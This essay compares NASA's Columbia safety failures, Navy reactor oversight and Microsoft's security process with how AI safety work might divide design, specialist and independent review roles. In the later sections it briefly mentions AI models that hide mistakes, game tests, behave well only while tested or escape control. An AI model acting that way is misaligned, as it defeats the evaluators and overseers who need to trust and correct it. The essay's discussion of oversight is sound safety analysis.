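Security specialists mainly defend against attackers, while safety engineers also deal with accidents. In *An Introduction to System Safety*, Leveson (2013), an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, writes that the explosion of several Atlas F missiles in their silos was one of the signs that the United States needed a new discipline of system safety.

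A system safety group looks for hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to an accident, and removes or controls them before one happens. Some hazards involve no broken part. For example, Russell's household robot might leave a pan on the stove, with the handle within a child's reach, while it answers the door. The robot, the stove and the pan may all be working as designed, so an engineer who checks each one separately will miss the danger.

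NASA was the first organisation outside the military to adopt system safety. After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, it built a safety programme that the National Academies describe as one of the best of its time. Decades later, NASA still had safety offices, but they had lost much of their influence.

### Why the Columbia investigators wanted an independent authority

In January 2003 a piece of foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the shuttle's wing. Some engineers wanted pictures of the damage, but managers decided they didn't need any. The shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

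The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) attributes the accident as much to NASA's culture and structure as to the foam strike. Foam had hit shuttles for 22 years without destroying one, and managers had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem. Safety staff attended the meetings about Columbia but did not challenge this view.

NASA had tried several times to make its safety staff independent. In 1967 Congress told it to create separate safety offices, but these got their money from the programmes they oversaw. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a commission called for an independent office with direct authority over safety. NASA created an office at its headquarters without giving it that authority, and safety staff elsewhere still depended on other programmes for funds. Government auditors criticised this in 1990, and the Columbia Accident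 Investigation Board found the same problem in 2003. A separate safety office can therefore have little independence, as with OpenAI's Superalignment team, which had its own leaders but not its own computers.

Independence can also disappear gradually. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld, in *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident*, describe a panel that NASA set up in 1981 to review hazards on the shuttle. Its members came from the safety organisations. The shuttle programme asked to send a few advisers, who later became members and then took leading roles. By 2000 the programme's representatives outnumbered the safety engineers, and one of them chaired the panel. By then the panel could review only unfamiliar problems, which excluded falling foam because NASA classed it as familiar.

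The shuttle programme also decided when it could ignore its own rules. NASA tracked 5,396 critical parts and conditions, of which 4,222 could lead to the loss of a shuttle. It had granted 3,222 waivers, which are permissions to fly even though something critical does not meet requirements. More than a third of these waivers had gone ten years without review.

The Board recommended giving these decisions to an independent technical authority. According to Spaceflight Now, this body would maintain the technical standards, and only it could grant waivers. It would decide which events were abnormal and check for itself whether a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for costs or deadlines. Stephen Turcotte, a Board member quoted by Warwick, said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins".

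Under this plan, the managers who needed Columbia to fly on time could not have declared falling foam normal on their own. The Board took the idea partly from the US Navy, which keeps authority over technical rules separate from the people who manage each submarine programme. The Navy had run nuclear reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident.

The Board's other model was the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently checks Air Force rockets before launch. These rockets failed 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial ones. Differences between the rockets could explain part of the gap. The Board also chose its three examples because of their good records, so it may have missed organisations with independent checks that still had accidents.

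NASA set up a new Engineering and Safety Center in July 2003, a month before the Board published its report. According to Cadence, the centre had the people and money that the old safety organisation lacked. But Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld pointed out that it had not yet established procedures for reviewing the safety of every programme, and that it did not include system safety engineering. NASA had therefore gained a group of experts, but not an authority that controls waivers.

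### Doing safe design and judging it

Independence can go too far if it cuts safety engineers off from the design. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld argue that safety engineers need to be independent of project managers but not of engineering. NASA did nearly the opposite. Its project managers paid for safety work and decided how much to buy, while its safety engineers belonged to quality assurance, a low-prestige group far from the main design work.

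People who only judge a finished design depend on what the designers tell them. The Board described NASA safety staff who could either approve the programme's analysis or argue against it in a meeting where the other side nearly always had more information. An engineer who has helped analyse the wing knows what questions to ask about it.

An engineer may be too lenient when judging a design she worked on, so somebody else should make the final judgement. That person needs enough technical knowledge to repeat the analysis, and a salary and budget that don't depend on the launch date. In the Navy's reactor programme, the body in charge of the technical rules is also responsible for safety, rather than a separate oversight office.

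### Who does which part of the work

Microsoft's process and the Board's recommendations suggest a similar division of labour, in which general engineers apply known methods, specialists invent new methods and handle unusual threats, and independent reviewers judge the result. The AI safety examples show how a company might adapt this division.

| Who | Computer security | Space flight | AI safety |
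|---|---|---|---|
| General engineers | Make threat models and run automatic checks on code | Design parts to meet the technical standards | Run agreed tests for reward hacking on every new model |
| Specialists | Build better tools and investigate new kinds of attack | Analyse hazards that involve several parts of the craft | Work out how to detect a model that hides its mistakes |
| Independent reviewers | Carry out the Final Security Review | Decide on waivers and readiness for launch | Judge whether the evidence supports releasing the model |

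Specialists and reviewers can belong to the same team. Microsoft's central group wrote the process, taught it and did the reviews. The group's reviews worked as an outside check because it was separate from the product teams and their deadlines. However, a group that invents a safety test may not notice that the test is poor, so an AI company would also need someone outside such a group to examine that group's methods.

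With this division, a university can decide task by task whether its ten specialists or its hundred computer scientists are better suited to the safety work. The hundred could run a well-designed test on their own models in half a day a week, but they would struggle to invent a test for deception in that time. Neither group should have the final word on a system it built, even if it means well.

### How far the comparison holds

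AI safety has fewer settled methods to teach than computer security. A security specialist can teach a programmer to prevent a buffer overrun in an afternoon, and a tool can then search for other examples. Nobody can give a machine-learning engineer equally reliable instructions for ensuring that a model that understands its user is also trying to help. The engineer can run tests, but Ren and colleagues found that some popular safety tests mostly measure capability.

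Safety engineers usually begin with clear requirements, such as how quickly a car must stop. Ward, writing for the University of York, thinks it is probably impossible to write down everything we care about as a goal for an AI system. He uses a scheme from DeepMind that divides technical AI safety into specification (defining what the system should do), robustness (making it cope with disturbances) and assurance (monitoring and controlling it in use). Established engineering methods should transfer most easily to robustness and assurance, because engineers normally settle the specification before they start.

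Standards may also fall behind the technology. In *Stuart Russell on AI Safety ... "I don't know"*, Ladkin (2024), a specialist in safety-critical computing, describes an international report on AI in safety systems that took many years to write and came out in January 2024. In his reading, the report's model of an AI component does not match the design of the AI-assisted control systems that engineers use. He adds that only one or two of the people he knew in this standards work had any experience of AI before it began. Experienced safety engineers would therefore also need time and effort to move into AI work.

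Microsoft and the Navy also differ in how they can respond to mistakes. Microsoft assumes that some flaws will survive every check and plans to fix them once somebody reports them. An AI company can do the same when a chatbot gives rude answers, but it can't patch a system that has escaped its control. The Navy is a better model for such failures, because a crew can't wait for a fix after the hull gives way. The Navy's task is easier in one respect, though, because a hull is no stronger during an inspection than at other times, whereas a capable AI system might behave well only while people are testing it.

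One reply is that computer security also lacked settled methods at the start, and Microsoft trained its staff without a complete theory of secure software. It wrote down its process only after the halt of 2002. It searched for flaws at the testing stage because its products had reached that stage, and decided later that this was good practice. In 2005, Lipner and Howard still found it very difficult to measure security reliably. The subject was also changing, as integer overflows, in which a number grows too large for the space that holds it, had become much more important in only four years.

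The reply is convincing where AI safety researchers can already produce a failure and study it. They can make a chatbot obey a forbidden request or catch a robot fooling its camera, much as a security expert can break into a program and show its author how. Specialists could start teaching these methods now and revise the course every year, as Microsoft does.

It is less convincing for failures that nobody knows how to test for. Four people could train 8,500 in a week because specialists had already worked out what to teach. Two of Microsoft's experts had published a textbook, *Writing Secure Code*, in December 2001, a month before the training, according to eWeek's timeline.
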